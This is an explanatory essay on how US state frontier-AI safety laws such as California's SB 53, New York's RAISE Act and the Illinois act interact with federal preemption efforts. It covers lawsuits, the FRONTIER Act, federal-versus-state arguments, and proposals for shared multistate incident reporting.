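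xAI's challenge to another California law will give an indication of how the Ninth Circuit sees AI disclosures. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including where it came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it contained personal or copyrighted material. On March 5, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that xAI had described its trade secrets only in general terms, while OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries.

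The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. According to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026), the judges seemed skeptical of the company and cited the climate decision. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the court had not published a ruling by November 28. A win for California would help it defend SB 53's factual requirements but would settle less about risk assessments, because the case concerns summaries of training data, which describe the past.

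xAI also argues that forced disclosure takes its trade secrets without compensation, contrary to the Fifth Amendment. The complaint has some force against AB 2013, which covers systems that companies released before the law existed. It is weaker against SB 53, which lets developers black out trade secrets in the documents they publish.

### What the president can do without Congress

Federal statutes override conflicting state laws under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, and so do federal regulations if Congress has given the agency power to adopt them. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials and does not displace state law by itself.

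President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order left every state AI law in force, but it directed the US Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with airline deregulation and vehicle emissions, where Congress itself restricted the states' powers.

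The Justice Department announced the task force to its employees in January 2026. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the internal memo said state laws could be challenged for interfering with interstate commerce, conflicting with existing federal regulations, or being otherwise unlawful. A conflict with federal regulations would be difficult to argue against the frontier laws, because Congress hasn't passed a statute on frontier AI safety.

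The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado in April, arguing that the state's law encouraged discrimination by race and sex. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. The case showed that a lawsuit can put pressure on legislators, but it did not settle whether the department's argument was right. As of early December, the department does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois act.

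In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responded that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law, and judges can disagree with that interpretation.

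The White House accord of September 29, 2026 has even less legal effect on the states. Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Signing it does not excuse a company from its duties under SB 53.

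### The bills in Congress

Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws for the administration. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal by Senator Ted Cruz that would have kept states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The White House tried again in March 2026 with a legislative framework under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports that the framework would have let states keep general laws against fraud and harm to consumers. California's case against OpenAI is also based on general laws, though the company could argue that an order on how it must test models would regulate development.

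The Great American AI Act, a June discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. In return, developers would have faced stricter federal rules than any state had adopted. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, whereas SB 53 has no express daily fine.

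The sponsors split the draft into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on July 23. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The bill would bar new state duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what the three state laws cover.

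Trahan has since changed course. Her November 19 summary calls for "floor preemption", which would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes.

| Federal action | Effect on the state frontier laws |
|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | None by itself, but officials can sue states and withhold some funds |
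| White House legislative framework, March 2026 | None unless Congress acts on it |
| Proposed FTC policy statement, July 2026 | None by itself, and courts could reject its reasoning |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 | Would bar new state duties in three areas if it became law |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Would displace only weaker state laws if it became law |

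The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the present Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills in the Senate need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto a bill that passes both chambers. A federal law therefore still needs some Republican support, and Republicans could demand stronger preemption in return than Trahan now proposes.

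A federal floor would also leave courts to decide which state laws are "more protective". For example, the federal law might require developers to report every escape from a test environment within 72 hours, while a state might require reports within 24 hours but only if someone was hurt. The state law would set a shorter deadline but cover fewer incidents. Congress could avoid that argument by telling courts to compare each requirement separately, or by stating that developers must follow both laws whenever they can.

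### One federal rule or several state laws?

One argument for a single federal rule is that a stolen model can cause harm in any state. Intelligence agencies may also know about a threat that no state official is allowed to read about. The June draft would have given the federal testing center $100 million a year for three years, far more than the few million dollars California expected its incident reporting to cost. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who opposes broad preemption, said on a panel that he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

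A single rule would also be cheaper to follow. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told the same panel that inconsistent state rules cost small businesses the most and could lead some services to leave a state. Three similar laws may be manageable, but ten more legislatures may not follow the same model. The later Congress acts, the more state laws it will have to reconcile. Congress also represents everyone a federal statute would affect, and such a statute would end most of the dispute over interstate commerce.

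The first argument for state action is that Congress has passed no law on frontier safety, while three states have each passed one. States can also try different methods. Illinois will show whether yearly audits find problems, New York will test registration, and Congress can copy whatever works. If Congress had banned such laws for three years, nobody would have that evidence. Fiefia, discussing a proposed preemption period, called three years "a lifetime in AI."

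States also provide a second set of enforcers. The federal testing center is already weak, and a future administration might choose not to enforce a good statute, but a state attorney general can still act. The three laws share definitions, which weakens the complaint that state rules form a patchwork. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that there was no evidence AI companies couldn't comply with existing state laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warns in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that Congress might adopt California's disclosure rules as the national limit. It wants federal agencies to be able to set minimum safety standards, which SB 53 doesn't allow any agency to do.

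Much of this disagreement depends on the quality of the federal law. A well-funded federal regulator with the power to inspect developers could do more than three states with disclosure rules, so giving up some state powers might be worthwhile. If the regulator had little money and depended on the White House, preemption would remove the only working enforcement. A federal floor would protect against that outcome, but companies would lose some of the uniformity they want.

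### When a federal report is enough

The state laws already let developers meet some requirements by following federal rules. In California, the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that tells the office it will follow the designated standard meets California's reporting duty as long as it complies with that standard. If it doesn't comply, it violates SB 53, so California's Attorney General could seek a penalty even if federal officials did nothing.

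The clause covers only incident reports. A developer would still have to meet California's requirements for a safety framework, transparency reports and summaries of internal risks. If the state designated a federal standard as strict enough, it could stop learning about incidents, because the standard does not have to require reports to California.

New York avoids this problem. Its office can also approve equivalent federal standards, but developers that use them must send the office copies of their federal reports, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California should add the same condition before it designates any federal standard. Illinois allows a broader substitution, but only by a federal law that also requires audits of incident reporting.

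No obvious federal standard exists yet for a state to designate. The White House has set up a voluntary process for frontier models, but it left the choice of a compute threshold to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring. In California, a guidance document can qualify even if it isn't compulsory for everyone, but officials would have trouble judging whether a largely confidential process was equivalent to the state's.

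The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a different Illinois bill, would have gone further. As Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it, the bill would have accepted a developer's agreement to follow the EU's safety requirements, or a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Accepting the EU's rules would have spared companies some duplicate work and relied on a regulator that can test models. But the bill was bad in other ways, because it would also have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly.

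Classified information sets a firmer limit on a state's authority. Federal rules restrict it to people who have a security clearance and need the information for their work, and the Atomic Energy Act separately protects nuclear weapon designs. If federal scientists found that a model could help design a nuclear weapon, the developer could not put the details in a report to an ordinary state office, even if state law required it.

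The Department of Homeland Security can sponsor clearances for state officials. Two or three cleared employees could read a classified report in a secure room and advise their agency on whether to act. They could not repeat the details in open court, so the state would need other evidence to prove a violation. Legislators could also require an unclassified version with the date of the incident, the model involved and the developer's response, as far as federal law allows. Otherwise, a company might treat an entire report as secret because one paragraph is classified.

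### One report for three states

From January 2027, a developer will have to report each critical safety incident to at least four offices in the three states, on different deadlines. If ten large developers also send each state a quarterly summary of internal risks, the states will receive 120 summaries a year, though only 40 may differ in substance. The volume of reporting could grow quickly, since Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the compute threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

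The states can reduce this duplicate work without waiting for Congress. They could agree on a single form that covers everything the three laws require, due by the shortest of the three deadlines. New York's office can adopt the form through its rules, and California and Illinois could accept it under their existing reporting powers. Each state would still receive a report under its own law, which is necessary for enforcement because an attorney general can only punish a failure to report to the office that the state's law names.

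A shared portal would save more work. State financial regulators have run one since 2008, the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, which lets mortgage lenders enter much of their information once for several states. New York's Department of Financial Services already uses it. But a portal for AI incidents would contain much more dangerous information, and a single break-in could expose the filings of every developer in all three states. The portal might be safer if it deleted its copy of each report after sending it to the agencies.

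Once a state has received a filing, sharing it with another state is legally harder. SB 53's clause on sharing incident and whistleblower reports refers to "appropriate state agencies". In California statutes, a state agency usually means one of California's own, so the clause probably doesn't cover New York's office. Under the California Public Records Act, a record that is exempt from public requests stays exempt when an agency gives it to another government agency that agrees to keep it confidential, but this doesn't clearly authorize the Office of Emergency Services to share it.

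Developers could solve much of the problem by checking a box on the common form that allows each state to discuss the report with the other two. A company that had told all three the same thing would have little reason to refuse. For companies that did refuse, New York's office could use its rulemaking power to require copies of their California and Illinois filings. The documents would then come directly from the developer, so California would not have to break any promise of confidentiality.

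Attorneys general have more practice at this, since they often sign agreements to share evidence and keep it confidential when several states investigate the same company. The 15 states that wrote to OpenAI could do the same. Such an agreement helps only after an investigation has begun. Each legislature would need to add a short clause allowing its agency to share reports with states that protect them equally well, so that officials could compare filings before then.
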